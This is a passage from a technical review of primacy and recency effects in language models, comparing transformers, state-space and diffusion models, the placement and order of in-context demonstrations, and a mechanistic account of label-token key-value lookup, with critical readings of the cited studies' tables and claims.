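Larger models show no primacy in their output on this test. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) repeated it on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and averaged the results over 5,000 shuffles. Five of the eight models had a clear peak at the next token. Llama, Mistral and Gemma slightly favoured the end of the list, but the curves were otherwise fairly flat. Ablating 100 attention heads tended to strengthen the recency effect.

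### Primacy without attention

Morita tested S4, a state-space model. Models of this type have no attention. They keep a state *h* of fixed size and update it with each input *x*:

hₜ = A hₜ₋₁ + B xₜ

Here A controls how much of the old state is kept, and B controls how the new input enters. Morita trained S4 from scratch on lists of 64, 128 or 256 different integers. After each list, the model received a series of test integers, about half of them from the list, and had to classify each one as on the list or not.

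S4 was most accurate on the first items, and this advantage lasted through the whole series of tests unless the list was too long for the model. It showed no recency effect, and was worst at recognising the last items when the test came immediately after them. This pattern can't come from human text, because the model was never trained on any.

The same pattern appeared when Morita froze the matrices behind A and B at their starting values. Training could then adjust only one part of the memory, the step size, which sets how far the state moves with each input. Small steps preserve old information but make neighbouring items harder to tell apart. Training moved most step sizes below 0.03, and they were smaller still for longer lists. This explains how S4 can retain early items, but Morita leaves open why it recalls them better than recent ones.

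An LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, also reads from left to right but was equally accurate at every position, so this reading order does not guarantee primacy. The recurrent network of Salvatore and colleagues may have behaved differently because it had to produce the whole list, not just recognise items from it. Morita also tested a transformer and Mamba, a newer state-space model, but both scored perfectly on even the hardest version of the task, so the results could not show whether either model remembers some positions better than others.

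In *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025) found primacy and recency effects in Mamba language models. They gave Falcon Mamba 7B and the 1.4-billion-parameter Mamba lists of 8 to 128 statements such as "Mike likes Sara", followed by an unfinished statement such as "Mike likes". Accuracy was higher for statements near the start and end of the list than for those in the middle. Accuracy in the middle dropped further when every statement used the same verb.

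Mamba's state consists of many separate channels, and in each channel, gates with values between 0 and 1 determine how much of the channel's state is kept at each new token. Airlangga and colleagues looked for channels in which most of the state would retain at least 70% of the first token's contribution until the end of the list. Many were in layer 17 of Falcon Mamba. In the three layers with the most such channels, they set these channels' gates to zero during the first statement, and recall of that statement fell sharply. Doing the same to randomly chosen channels made little difference.

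The experiment is good evidence that the first statement depends on those channels. It doesn't explain why the first statement does better than the tenth. The contribution of token *j* to the final state is

(Aⱼ₊₁ × Aⱼ₊₂ × … × A_T) Bⱼ xⱼ

so earlier tokens pass through more gates. If every gate is 0.999, the first of 400 tokens keeps 67% of its strength and the 200th keeps 82%. A channel with a long memory preserves the middle even better than the start.

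Mamba may show primacy because its state is normally zero before the first token, which could favour whatever enters first. In another of their experiments, giving layer 31 random starting values improved recall in the middle of the list and flattened the U-shaped recall curve. Recency is easier to explain, because late items have passed through fewer gates. Inserting random words between the list and the question lowered accuracy most for recent items, much as a distracting task removes recency in people.

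### Comparing the two families directly

In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) gave the same prompts to four transformers and three recurrent or state-space models. Each prompt repeated one word 3 to 40 times, followed each time by different random words, and ended with the repeated word. They then measured how much probability each model gave to each word that had followed the repeated word earlier in the prompt.

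All seven models favoured these words over the rest, but they differed in which ones they favoured most. Mistral favoured late ones and Falcon-Mamba early ones. RecurrentGemma, which combines recurrence with some local attention, favoured both early and late ones. Gemma shifted from favouring middle ones to favouring late ones as the number of repetitions grew. No pattern separated transformers from the other models.

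The mechanisms of serial recall also looked similar in the transformers and the state-space models. In the transformers, ablating induction heads reduced serial recall more than ablating random heads in 13 of 16 comparisons. The state-space models have no heads, so Bajaj and colleagues removed the 5% of channels that contributed most to the correct prediction. This cut Falcon-Mamba's recall signal by 93%, while removing random channels cut it by 11%.

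With a more realistic task, a difference does appear. Behera, Solanki and Anand (2026), in *Mixing Matters*, returned to the question-answering data of the original *Lost in the Middle*. For each of 800 questions, they moved the document containing the answer through ten positions among the same nine other documents. Primacy is accuracy with the answer at the start minus accuracy with it in the middle, and recency is the same for the end. In percentage points:

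| Model | Primacy | Recency |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B (transformer) | +5.2 | +7.5 |
| Mamba 2.8B | −0.1 | +7.7 |
| Mamba-2 2.7B | −1.8 | +10.5 |

All three models were trained on the same text, so training data is unlikely to explain the difference. But they also differ in depth and position encoding. A closer comparison used two 8-billion-parameter versions of Mamba-2 trained on the same data, one with some attention layers and one with none. Primacy was 2.7 points with attention and 0.8 without, a difference that could be chance.

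Prompt wording had an effect at least as large. Primacy in a state-space model rose from 0 to 10.3 points when the question came both before and after the documents instead of only after them. A different template reduced the transformer's primacy from 7.0 to 0.5 points.

These results show that attention is neither necessary nor sufficient for primacy. S4 and Mamba can show primacy without attention, and T5 has attention but shows no primacy on free recall. At most, attention makes primacy more likely on some tasks, such as answering Behera and colleagues' questions. So we can't assume that attention is responsible when a transformer favours early items.

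Training on human text isn't necessary for primacy either, although it may contribute. Wang and colleagues argued in 2023 that ChatGPT's preference for early labels comes from human biases in its training text, but Morita notes that Wang's team numbered the labels in the order they appeared. A preference for low numbers, which are more common in text, would have produced the same result.

### How far recalling a list resembles learning from demonstrations

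A large model that changes its answer when four example film reviews are reordered has probably not forgotten any of them. Transformers can recall much longer lists. Morita's made no errors on lists of up to 256 integers, and the small Llama of Salvatore and colleagues recalled 64 nouns almost perfectly, though both were trained specifically for those tasks. The large model is probably weighing or interpreting the reviews differently, which a recall score does not measure.

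The answer to a recall question is also in the list, whereas the query in the film prompt is about a new review. A model that could reproduce every word of the demonstrations would still have to decide whether "Lovely songs, but the story drags" is negative. In free recall, the transformers showed primacy by beginning at the start of the list, which has no counterpart when the answer is a single word.

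The prompts in *Beyond Semantics* resemble the film prompt in that the same cue recurs with different continuations, as "Sentiment:" does. But the continuations are random words, so there is no rule to learn. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* includes a task that models have to learn from demonstrations. The prompt contained lists of 14 letters, each followed by a copy, and ended with a new list to reproduce. Llama and Qwen learned the task, and ablating induction heads harmed their performance more than ablating random heads.

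List recall and learning from demonstrations can therefore use some of the same mechanisms, at least when the task is copying. Mistral and Gemma did not reliably learn even this task. For more abstract tasks, the paper suggests other mechanisms, such as task vectors, which are internal summaries of what the demonstrations have in common. Recall tests help identify which architectures can produce primacy, but they are poor evidence of which demonstration will most influence a classification.

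### Demonstration order with and without a causal mask

Xiang, Yan and colleagues (2024) made a comparison like the one between T5 and the recurrent network, but with real demonstrations. In *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models*, they tested four models that have a causal mask and three that read the whole prompt in both directions. For each test question, they drew ten demonstrations and tried them in 20 random orders. They then counted the questions that a model got right by majority vote over the orders but wrong in at least one order.

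They used SST-5, which has film reviews with five levels of sentiment, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The last two columns give the share of questions whose answer depended on order in this sense, in percent:

| Model | Reads the prompt | SST-5 majority-vote accuracy | SST-5 order-dependent | MMLU order-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL | in both directions | 48.9 | 19.1 | 10.0 |
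| Flan-T5-XXL | in both directions | 36.4 | 6.7 | 11.1 |
| Flan-UL2 | in both directions | 55.0 | 10.1 | 9.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | left to right | 49.0 | 55.7 | 23.7 |
| Llama-2-13B | left to right | 48.3 | 58.4 | 19.5 |
| Vicuna-7B | left to right | 49.4 | 44.9 | 24.7 |
| Vicuna-13B | left to right | 50.2 | 54.1 | 18.3 |

Xiang and colleagues emphasise the contrast between 6.7% and 58.4%, but it involves the least accurate model in the table, and a model that gave every review the same label would score a perfect 0%. Flan-UL2 is a fairer comparison because it was the most accurate on SST-5 and still scored only 10.1%. But Google had also fine-tuned the Flan models on a large collection of tasks with instructions, so they may depend less on the demonstrations. The mask is a plausible cause of the difference, but this comparison can't isolate its effect.

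Xiang and colleagues' explanation is that the first demonstration cannot attend to the other nine, while the last can. To check this, they placed one demonstration at each position in turn and compared its vectors. In Flan-T5-XL, the similarity between positions was generally above 0.90. In Llama-2-7B, it fell as low as 0.55, and the vectors from the first position differed most from the rest.

*Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) provides more direct evidence that answers are affected when earlier tokens can't use information from later ones. When a prompt lists answer options before the passage they refer to, the options' vectors can't contain information from the passage. Replacing those vectors with ones computed after the passage raised accuracy by 6.0 points. The same limit applies to any strictly left-to-right model, with or without attention.

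The mask could favour either early or late tokens, so it does not necessarily lead to primacy. In the structural theories, it favours early tokens because they have more routes to the output. Xiang and colleagues argue that it gives late demonstrations richer vectors, but their measure of order sensitivity does not record whether early or late demonstrations had more influence.

Their remedy, InfoAC, is a form of fine-tuning that needs no labelled answers. It keeps the model's original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones with two aims:

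1. The vectors of a demonstration in an early position should resemble those that an unmodified copy of the model computes when the same demonstration comes last.
2. The vector at the end of the prompt, from which the model predicts its answer, should be similar for every order of the demonstrations.

In separate runs on SST-5, fine-tuning Llama-2-7B for the first aim alone reduced its share of order-dependent questions from 56.6% to 27.1%, and fine-tuning for both aims reduced it to 15.9%. Majority-vote accuracy rose slightly, from 50.1% to 51.8%. On QQP, where the model decides whether two questions mean the same thing, the share fell from 74.9% to 9.5%. The benefit was smaller when prompts had many more demonstrations than in training. For a model trained on prompts with ten demonstrations, the share fell from 64.3% to 38.5% on prompts with fifty. Choosing demonstrations similar to the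 query, without fine-tuning, did not reduce order sensitivity.

InfoAC keeps the causal mask, so the first demonstration's vectors cannot depend on which demonstrations follow it in a particular prompt. Xiang and colleagues' claim that InfoAC lets a token access information from later tokens therefore can't be literally true. Fine-tuning can only add what later demonstrations typically contain, or teach the rest of the model to ignore the difference.

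They also found that the 13-billion-parameter models were not consistently steadier than the 7-billion ones. Li and colleagues later found that larger models were slightly less sensitive to order, although GPT-5 Nano was an exception and seemed especially sensitive.

Other methods change the mask itself. *RoToR* (2025) describes several attempts, although Xiang and colleagues expected such changes to damage a model badly without extensive retraining. PCW and Set-Based Prompting process each segment of the prompt separately and give all segments the same position numbers, so their order cannot matter. However, no segment can attend to any other. A later method, PINE, lets every segment attend to all the others and keeps the normal left-to-right order of tokens within each segment.

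## Moving the whole block of examples within the prompt

In *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, Cobbina and Zhou kept five demonstrations in a fixed order and moved the whole block to different parts of the prompt. They describe the result as a primacy bias, which they link to *Birth of a Transformer*.

Prompts for chat models have two parts. The system prompt, which a developer usually writes, gives general instructions, and the user message contains the request. Cobbina and Zhou tested four placements:

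| Placement | Order of the text |
|---|---|
| Start of system prompt | demonstrations, instructions / query |
| End of system prompt | instructions, demonstrations / query |
| Start of user message | instructions / demonstrations, query |
| End of user message | instructions / query, demonstrations |

The slash marks the boundary between the system prompt and the user message. Demonstrations usually go at the start of the user message, so that position was the default.

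They tested ten open models from the Qwen, Llama 3, Mistral and Cohere families, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on eight tasks with 200 test items each. The tasks were news classification (AG News), judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), multiple-choice exam questions (ARC and MMLU), reading comprehension (SQuAD), school maths (GSM8K) and summarisation (CNN/DailyMail and XSum).

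### Two measures of the effect

Cobbina and Zhou call their measures accuracy change and prediction change:

- accuracy change = score with the demonstrations in a given place − score without demonstrations
- prediction change = number of answers that differ from those under the default placement / number of queries

For example, putting the demonstrations at the start of the system prompt changed 20 of the 8-billion-parameter Cohere model's 200 MMLU answers from wrong to right and 3 from right to wrong, a net accuracy gain of 8.5 percentage points.

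Prediction change also includes changes that have no net effect on accuracy. Moving the block from before the query to after it changed 45.5% of Qwen 1.5B's AG News answers (91 of 200) and lowered its accuracy from 69% to 56%, a net loss of 26 correct answers. The other 65 changes either cancelled out or replaced one wrong answer with another.

A predicted summary counts as changed if its ROUGE-L score differs by more than 0.05. ROUGE-L measures how much of a reference summary's word sequence the prediction reproduces, so two very different summaries with similar scores count as the same prediction.

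### Scores in the four places

Averaging the published scores over the ten models gives the following, with all measures on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Task and measure | Start of system prompt | End of system prompt | Start of user message | End of user message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, accuracy | 80.4 | 80.5 | 79.6 | 77.3 |
| MNLI, accuracy | 34.1 | 34.0 | 33.3 | 33.0 |
| ARC, accuracy | 79.5 | 81.0 | 79.7 | 74.0 |
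| MMLU, accuracy | 68.8 | 69.4 | 68.7 | 45.0 |
| SQuAD, exact match | 62.7 | 62.7 | 61.4 | 46.7 |
| GSM8K, word overlap (F1) | 29.2 | 34.7 | 35.2 | 31.7 |
| CNN/DailyMail, ROUGE-L | 24.7 | 24.4 | 24.5 | 17.6 |
| XSum, ROUGE-L | 19.8 | 21.9 | 22.7 | 14.7 |

The end of the user message was the worst place for the examples on every task except GSM8K. We can't draw conclusions from the MNLI results, because every model scored close to 33%, the score expected from guessing among three possible answers.

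Cobbina and Zhou also report that the effect weakens as models grow, though unevenly. On MMLU, the accuracy of each model was as follows, in percent:

| Model | Start of user message | End of user message |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 50 | 38 |
| Qwen 7B | 69 | 41 |
| Qwen 72B | 81 | 82 |
| Llama 3 3B | 57 | 23 |
| Llama 3 8B | 58 | 57 |
| Llama 3 70B | 81 | 77 |
| Cohere 8B | 93 | 5 |
| Cohere 32B | 96 | 86 |
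| Mistral 7B | 46 | 29 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 56 | 12 |

The largest Qwen and Llama models lost little or nothing. But Llama 3 8B was also almost unaffected, and Mixtral lost far more than the smaller Mistral 7B. Cohere 8B accounts for more than a third of the average drop.

The best position also varied. Llama 3 70B usually did best with the demonstrations at the start of the user message, though mostly by a point or two. With 200 test items, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of nearly 3 points, so differences this small could easily be due to chance.

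On GSM8K, however, Llama 3 70B scored about 6 with the demonstrations anywhere in the system prompt, 12 with them at the start of the user message and 42 with them after the query. Cobbina and Zhou take this as a sign that model capacity changes the effect of position. But they report only F1 for this task, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. If the reference is the dataset's full worked solution, a correct one-word answer scores 3.9 against a 50-word solution. Llama may have given only the final number in one condition and written out its working in another, while solving about as many problems in each.

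### Early against late, or before against after the query

A primacy bias should produce differences among the three placements before the query, but such differences are hard to find. Cobbina and Zhou compared the placements on MMLU with Wilcoxon signed-rank tests, which pair each model's scores and rank the differences by size. The three earlier placements did not differ significantly from one another (p > 0.4). The clearest result was that each of them worked significantly better than putting the demonstrations after the query, at the end of the user message (p between 0.02 and 0.05).

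The three placements did not differ significantly, but ten models are too few to detect a difference of a point or two. The other tasks don't show a consistent primacy effect either. On XSum, scores rose as the block moved from the start of the system prompt toward the query, and on GSM8K, average scores were lowest with the block at the very start.

The experiment is also a weak test of early versus late placement, because the first three positions are so close together. Moving the block from the start to the end of the system prompt shifts it past only the task instructions, which are about 50 or 60 words long for AG News and MMLU. Moving it from there to the start of the user message shifts it past only the markers that separate the system prompt from the user message. A test of primacy would need to move the block much further while keeping it before the query, for instance by adding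 irrelevant text before or after the block.

Another problem with inferring primacy from the low scores after the query is that the models did worse than with no demonstrations at all. If late demonstrations had little influence, accuracy should have been about the same. An appendix counts how many MMLU answers each placement changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong. The baseline must be the prompt without demonstrations, because the table also lists changes for the default placement, which the caption names as the baseline. By these counts, demonstrations before the query raised average accuracy by between 0 and 1.3 points, while demonstrations after it lowered average accuracy by 20 points. All ten models lost accuracy when the demonstrations came after the query, and Cohere 8B fell from about 85% to 5%.

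The main text gives a different baseline, an average of 33.6% without demonstrations, which would make the demonstrations look very helpful. The counts imply an average of about 69%, and they are more believable because they match the published difference between the two user-message placements for every model except Mixtral. So the late demonstrations had a large, harmful influence on most of these models. That would fit a recency bias at least as well as a primacy bias.

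### Why demonstrations after the query do harm

Cobbina and Zhou suggest two causes, one in the architecture and one in the training data. In the architecture, they suggest, the causal mask gives early tokens a disproportionate effect on everything after them. The structural theories also predict that early tokens have more influence. It should then matter whether the demonstrations come before or after the instructions, but on MMLU this made no clear difference.

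Another effect of the mask fits the results better. When the demonstrations come after the query, the query's vectors can't contain information from them, so only later tokens can combine the two.

*Lost in the Prompt Order* gives strong evidence for this mechanism, using passages instead of demonstrations. Ok and Lee gave 21 models multiple-choice questions about a passage. Accuracy averaged 69.3% when the passage came before the question and options, and 54.5% when it came after them, which was hardly better than with no passage. The models could repeat the options about equally well in both orders, so they had not forgotten them. Adding a second copy of the options to the prompt after the passage, where they could attend to it, recovered 8.2 points of the lost accuracy.

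The gap was only 2.3 points in Flan-T5, whose encoder has no causal mask. BERT and similar models had no gap, but they scored at or below chance, so this is no evidence about the mask. Larger models have the problem too. Gemini 3 Flash lost 11.8 points when the passage came last, but only 2.0 when it reasoned step by step before answering. The reasoning comes after the whole prompt, so each step can draw on both the question and the passage. This may also be why late demonstrations did less harm on GSM8K, where many of the models probably wrote out a solution.

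This mechanism can explain why late demonstrations might fail to help, but not why they would make a model perform much worse than it would with none, since the late passages in Ok and Lee's test did little harm.

The query's distance from the answer could account for the rest. In the film prompt, moving the demonstrations after the query would put "Lovely songs, but the story drags" at the top and end the prompt with "Wooden acting and a dull script. Sentiment: negative". The model would have to go back past four solved reviews to find the one that needs an answer. It might instead classify the last review again, continue the series with a new one, or comment on the examples. Cohere 8B's 5% on MMLU suggests this kind of failure, because guessing among four options would give 25%. Cobbina and Zhou's scoring software marks a reply as wrong if it can't match the reply to an option, so their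 accuracy figures don't distinguish wrong answers from replies the software couldn't match.

Three of six models, including the two largest, wrote their best summaries of long book chapters when the demonstrations came after the query. These prompts were about 23,000 tokens long, so distance between the query and the answer can't always be harmful by itself. But the appendix that reports this test also lists a context window of 1,000 tokens for the models, so it is unclear how much of each prompt they received.

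A simple control would be to repeat the query after the demonstrations, which should restore accuracy if distance is the problem. Cobbina and Zhou did not try this. Their template for the last placement also differs slightly from the others by adding the words "Answer this question" before the query.

Cobbina and Zhou's other explanation is that instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, usually puts demonstrations in the same few places, so a model may misread a prompt that has them elsewhere. This would help explain why families of models differ so much, and why a Cohere model could fail where a Llama model of the same size did not. They offer it as a hypothesis and did not test it. Ok and Lee tested a similar idea for passages and found almost the same gap in models before and after instruction tuning (14.7 and 14.1 points). Five examples of the unfamiliar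 order raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. Instruction tuning is therefore not the main cause for passages. Demonstrations may be different, because the model also has to tell the examples from the actual request.

Cobbina and Zhou propose two remedies, also untested. One is to collect queries whose best placement is known, and choose the placement for a new query by a vote among the collected queries nearest to it. The other is to fine-tune models on prompts with demonstrations in random positions. Comparing a model before and after this fine-tuning would be a good test of the training-data explanation.

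### Diffusion models, in which the query can go anywhere

If the causal mask were the only reason to put demonstrations before the query, their position should not affect the performance of a model without the mask. Diffusion language models make this testable. They start with blanks in place of the answer and fill them in over many steps, and every token can attend to text on both sides. The query can therefore come before, after or among the demonstrations. *Multi-Target Few-Shot Prompting with Diffusion Language Models* (Xue, Li and Saha, 2026) has such models answer several queries at once, with the queries scattered among the demonstrations.

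Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where to Place the Query?*, tested two diffusion models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. They fixed a sequence of demonstrations, usually four, and inserted the query at every possible point, which gives five positions. The tasks were GSM8K, MATH, writing short programs (MBPP), Sudoku, and Countdown, a number puzzle. At the two ends, accuracy was as follows, in percent:

| Task | LLaDA, query last | LLaDA, query first | Dream, query last | Dream, query first |
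|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 70.8 | 61.4 | 74.4 | 63.3 |
| MATH | 23.6 | 20.0 | 30.0 | 22.8 |
| MBPP | 48.8 | 41.0 | 65.2 | 46.3 |
| Sudoku | 79.0 | 83.0 | 30.0 | 86.4 |
| Countdown | 31.0 | 32.0 | 48.1 | 34.7 |

With the query last, all the demonstrations come before it, as in an ordinary prompt. LLaDA and Dream both did better this way on maths and programming, so the advantage of putting demonstrations first does not depend on a causal mask. On Sudoku, both did better with the query first, Dream by an enormous margin. Li and colleagues group Countdown with Sudoku as a task that requires a view of the whole problem, but on Countdown LLaDA was about equally accurate with the query first or last, and Dream was clearly more accurate with it last. Their general claim about such tasks therefore depends mostly on Sudoku.

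They also compared the effect of query position with the effect of choosing different demonstrations, much as *Order Matters* did for order and selection. On GSM8K, accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.2 points across positions and 1.4 points across sets of demonstrations, so they conclude that the two matter about equally. But LLaDA had a gap of 9.4 points between the end positions on this task, which implies a standard deviation of at least 3.0 across five positions. Unless the two measurements used different conditions, the paper understates how much position matters.

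### Nearby examples and the order of writing

Li and colleagues give two reasons for these effects. One is what they call a recency effect in attention. Averaged over all layers and steps, query tokens attended most to the demonstrations next to the query. With no causal mask, these can be on either side, so a demonstration after the query can benefit as much as one before it. In an ordinary prompt, with the query at the end, this preference for nearby text would look like recency, the opposite of primacy. However, attention weights alone don't show which demonstrations affected the answer.

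The other reason is the order in which the model fills in the blanks. On 200 GSM8K problems, the model wrote its solution almost strictly from left to right when the query came last. When the query came first, it filled in both ends of the solution before the middle. Li and colleagues argue that maths problems need to be solved in order because each step depends on the one before, while a model solving Sudoku benefits from working on several parts of the grid at once.

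This could reconcile their results with those of Ok and Lee, who found almost no gap in Dream when they moved a passage from before a multiple-choice question to after it. A single-letter answer has no writing order to disturb. But the evidence is only correlational. Showing that writing order causes the difference would require leaving the query in place and forcing the model to fill in the blanks in another order. The training data could also explain the difference, since the unsolved problem normally comes last in text with worked examples.

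### Choosing the position by confidence

Because the best position depends on the task, Li and colleagues propose choosing it separately for each query. Their method, Auto-ICL, needs no labelled answers:

1. Insert the query at each of the N + 1 possible positions among N demonstrations.
2. Let the model generate a full answer for each position.
3. At every step, record the probability of the model's top choice for each token of the answer, and average these over all tokens and steps.
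4. Keep the answer from the position with the highest average.

The average confidence has to include the early steps, because a diffusion model tends to fill in a blank only when it is nearly certain. Its confidence at that moment is therefore close to 1 whether the answer is right or wrong. Average confidence over the whole process correlated much better with accuracy.

Auto-ICL beat putting the query at either end of the prompt on MATH, Sudoku and Countdown in both models. On Countdown, it raised LLaDA's score from 32.0% to 42.2%. But on MBPP in both models, and on GSM8K in Dream (71.2% against 74.4%), it did worse than putting the query last. With four demonstrations, it also has to generate five full answers for every query. Li and colleagues report almost no extra delay because the five can run in parallel, but they still take about five times as much computation.

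Li and colleagues describe Auto-ICL as approaching the best possible choice of position, which would give LLaDA 82.8% on GSM8K. But Auto-ICL reached 71.0%, barely above the 70.8% with the query last. The 82.8% also overstates the benefit of choosing a position, because it counts a problem as solved if any of the five positions produces the right answer, and five attempts would solve more problems than one even if position had no effect. Auto-ICL's gains have a similar problem, since it picks the most confident of five answers. Li and colleagues could have separated this effect from the benefit of a better position by keeping the query last and generating five answers with different sets of demonstrations.

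## Examples stored as a key-value memory at the label tokens

In November 2026, Gao and Gao traced how three base models (models without instruction tuning) get from the demonstrations in a prompt to an answer, which reordering the demonstrations doesn't show. The models were Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They concluded that the models use the demonstrations as a key-value memory, with one entry at each label token. They also found that some attention heads pull the answer toward the latest label while others push it away.

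A key-value memory stores each item as a key, which is used to find the item, and a value, which holds its content. *Key-value memory in the brain* (Gershman, Fiete and Irie, 2025) compares the keys to a book's index and the values to the text on the page. Attention works this way, and *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls attention a short-term memory, in contrast to the long-term associations in the weights.

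### One prompt, layer by layer

Gao and Gao mostly used labels with no relevant meaning, such as "foo" and "bar", so a model could learn how to use them only from the prompt. In their format, the film prompt would look like this:

```
A warm and funny film -> foo
The plot drags from the first scene -> bar
I would happily watch it again -> foo
Wooden acting and a dull script -> bar
Lovely songs, but the story drags ->
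```

Qwen3-4B has 36 layers, numbered from 0, with 32 attention heads in each. According to Gao and Gao's account, it would process the prompt roughly as follows:

1. In layers 1 to 9, sixteen heads detect that the second "foo" and the second "bar" repeat earlier labels.
2. In layers 10 to 23, about twenty heads attend from each label token back to its sentence and add the sentence's class to the label token's vector. The vector for the first "bar" then contains both the label "bar" and the fact that the review before it was negative. Gao and Gao call these heads writers.
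3. In layers 22 and 23, two heads add the class of the query sentence to the vector of the final arrow, where the model makes its prediction.
4. In the upper layers, about ninety heads attend from the final arrow to the label tokens. They match the query's class against the class in each label token's key, and copy the label from its value. Gao and Gao call these heads readers. The query is a negative review, so the two "bar" tokens get more of their attention.
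5. The last six layers convert most of what the readers have copied into a higher probability for "bar".

The readers resemble induction heads, except that they look for an earlier sentence of the same class instead of an earlier copy of the same token.

### Separating the key from the value

Gao and Gao measured effects on the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. They used natural logarithms, so the margin is in nats. At a margin of 1 nat, the correct label is about 2.7 times as probable as the other, and at 2 nats, about 7.4 times.

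Researchers used activation patching to find out what the keys and values contain. They ran a model on two versions of a prompt that differed in one respect, then copied selected activations from the second run into the first. If this moves the answer toward the second version's answer, the copied activations carry information about the difference.

In one experiment, they exchanged the two labels throughout the prompt and kept every sentence. In another, they kept the labels and replaced one demonstration's sentence with a sentence of the other class. As a control, they replaced a sentence with a different one of the same class and length. The table gives the effects on Qwen3-4B's margin in nats. The last two columns come from patching only the label tokens' keys or values in the eight readers with the sharpest preference for matching labels:

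| Change to the prompt | Effect of the whole change | Patching keys | Patching values |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two labels exchanged | −7.18 | +0.56 | −2.16 |
| One sentence from the other class | −2.87 | −0.55 | +0.10 |
| One sentence from the same class | +0.08 | within ±0.06 | within ±0.06 |

Swapping the labels changed the answer through the values, and changing a sentence's class changed it through the keys. The control shows that the keys don't affect the answer by identifying the particular sentence. Eight readers account for only part of each effect. Gao and Gao reproduced 86% of the effect of swapping the labels by patching the label tokens' values for every head in layers 21 to 29, while patching random sets of heads moved the margin by at most 0.03 nats.

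Patching both keys and values at the label tokens in every layer reproduced the exchange exactly in all three models. This result doesn't show how the models work. The two prompts differ only at the label tokens, which affect other tokens only through their keys and values, so patching both must give the same answer as the second prompt. The same would happen in an untrained transformer, as a reviewer pointed out to Gao and Gao, who treat the result only as a check on their software.

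The evidence for separating key from value is weaker for SmolLM3 and Llama, because the effects Gao and Gao tabulate for these models come from patching keys and values together. In Llama, patching the label tokens after a change of sentence had an effect mainly in layers 7 to 20 of 28. This fits the account, since the model would not yet have written the class to those tokens in earlier layers and would already have read it by later ones.

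The readers' outputs also carry much of the effect of changing a sentence's class. Patching only the outputs of twenty readers in Qwen reproduced 60% of this effect (−1.08 of −1.80 nats, on prompts with rare words as labels). In SmolLM3 it reproduced the whole effect, and in Llama about half.

Removing any single reader, by replacing its output with its average over many prompts, has little effect. In Qwen, removing the most important reader caused a drop of 0.09 nats, while removing twenty together caused a drop of 0.74. Removing twenty random heads from the same layers made almost no difference. Gao and Gao's explanation is that no head directly adds more than 0.2 nats to the answer, so it takes many heads to produce a clear preference.

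If a key is missing, later parts of the circuit cannot make up for it. On tasks such as telling whether a word has an odd or even number of letters, the models never learned from the demonstrations, and Gao and Gao found no simple representation of the class at the final arrow. When they wrote the class into both the label tokens and the query, accuracy rose from 50% to 71%. Writing it into only one of them did not help.

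### The gate and the attention sink

Most text contains no demonstrations, so a model that copied an earlier label after every arrow would usually be wrong. Gao and Gao found that the lookup depends on whether labels repeat. The model gave the right label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, 60–80% with two, and 96% with six. The first figure is below 50% because the model often gave neither label. A label that appeared only once could still be retrieved if other labels in the prompt repeated.

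After the early heads detect a repeat, heads in layers 20 to 23 bring that information to the final arrow, where it forms a signal that Gao and Gao call the gate. The gate mainly lowers the readers' score for the first token of the prompt, their attention sink, and so leaves more attention for the label tokens. One reader in layer 29 gave the sink 91% of its attention when four demonstrations had four different labels, but 21% when two labels each appeared twice.

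The softmax formula shows why lowering one score has such a large effect. Suppose that *n* of *N* demonstrations match the query's class, that each matching label token has a score of *L*, and that each of the others has a score of 0. If the sink has a score of *S* and the rest of the prompt contributes *r* to the sum, the matching labels receive this share of attention:

share = n × eᴸ / (n × eᴸ + (N − n) + r + eˢ)

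With two matches among four demonstrations, L = 1, S = 4 and r = 0, the matching labels get 9% of the attention and the sink gets 88%. In one reader, adding the gate signal lowered the sink's score by 3.25 nats relative to the matching labels. A drop of that size here would raise the matching labels' share to 57% and reduce the sink's to 22%.

For these heads, high attention to the start of the prompt mostly means that they are not using the demonstrations, rather than that they give the first one more weight. The first token still has some effect. Setting its value to zero in the reader layers worsened predictions by 0.33 nats when no label repeated, but by almost nothing when labels did repeat. Replacing its value with one from another prompt worsened them by 1.50 nats.

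Parts of the gate remain unexplained. Removing the sixteen repeat detectors only roughly halved the difference in the gate signal between prompts with and without repeated labels. Only a quarter to a third of the signal's effect on the answer passed through the queries of the twenty readers that Gao and Gao tested. The gate is also weaker in Llama, which gave a label on 67% of prompts without repeats, compared with 10% for Qwen.

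Gao and Gao have better evidence of why a gate develops, from small transformers they trained from scratch on an artificial version of the task. No gate formed when the demonstrations reliably predicted the answer. When Gao and Gao made the answers unpredictable in prompts without repeated labels, a gate formed in all four training runs that learned the task.

They also fitted the softmax formula to prompts with twelve demonstrations, and it described most heads well. With eighteen demonstrations, the formula overestimated the attention to matching labels in more than 90% of heads. The layer-29 reader gave matching labels 18% of its attention when there were six of them and 19% when there were nine. For a head like this, adding a demonstration mostly takes attention away from other demonstrations of the same class.

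### Why order still affects the lookup

If a model finds labels by content, the order of the demonstrations should not matter. Gao and Gao report that shuffling twelve demonstrations left the average margin unchanged but changed it by more than a nat on half the prompts. The average margin was only 0.68 nats, so changes of this size can easily reverse an answer.

The unchanged average is weak evidence that order doesn't affect the model's predictions. If the demonstrations are already in random order, shuffling them produces another random order, so even a model that always repeated the last label would have the same average margin before and after. A test for recency bias has to compare prompts where the correct label comes early with prompts where it comes late.

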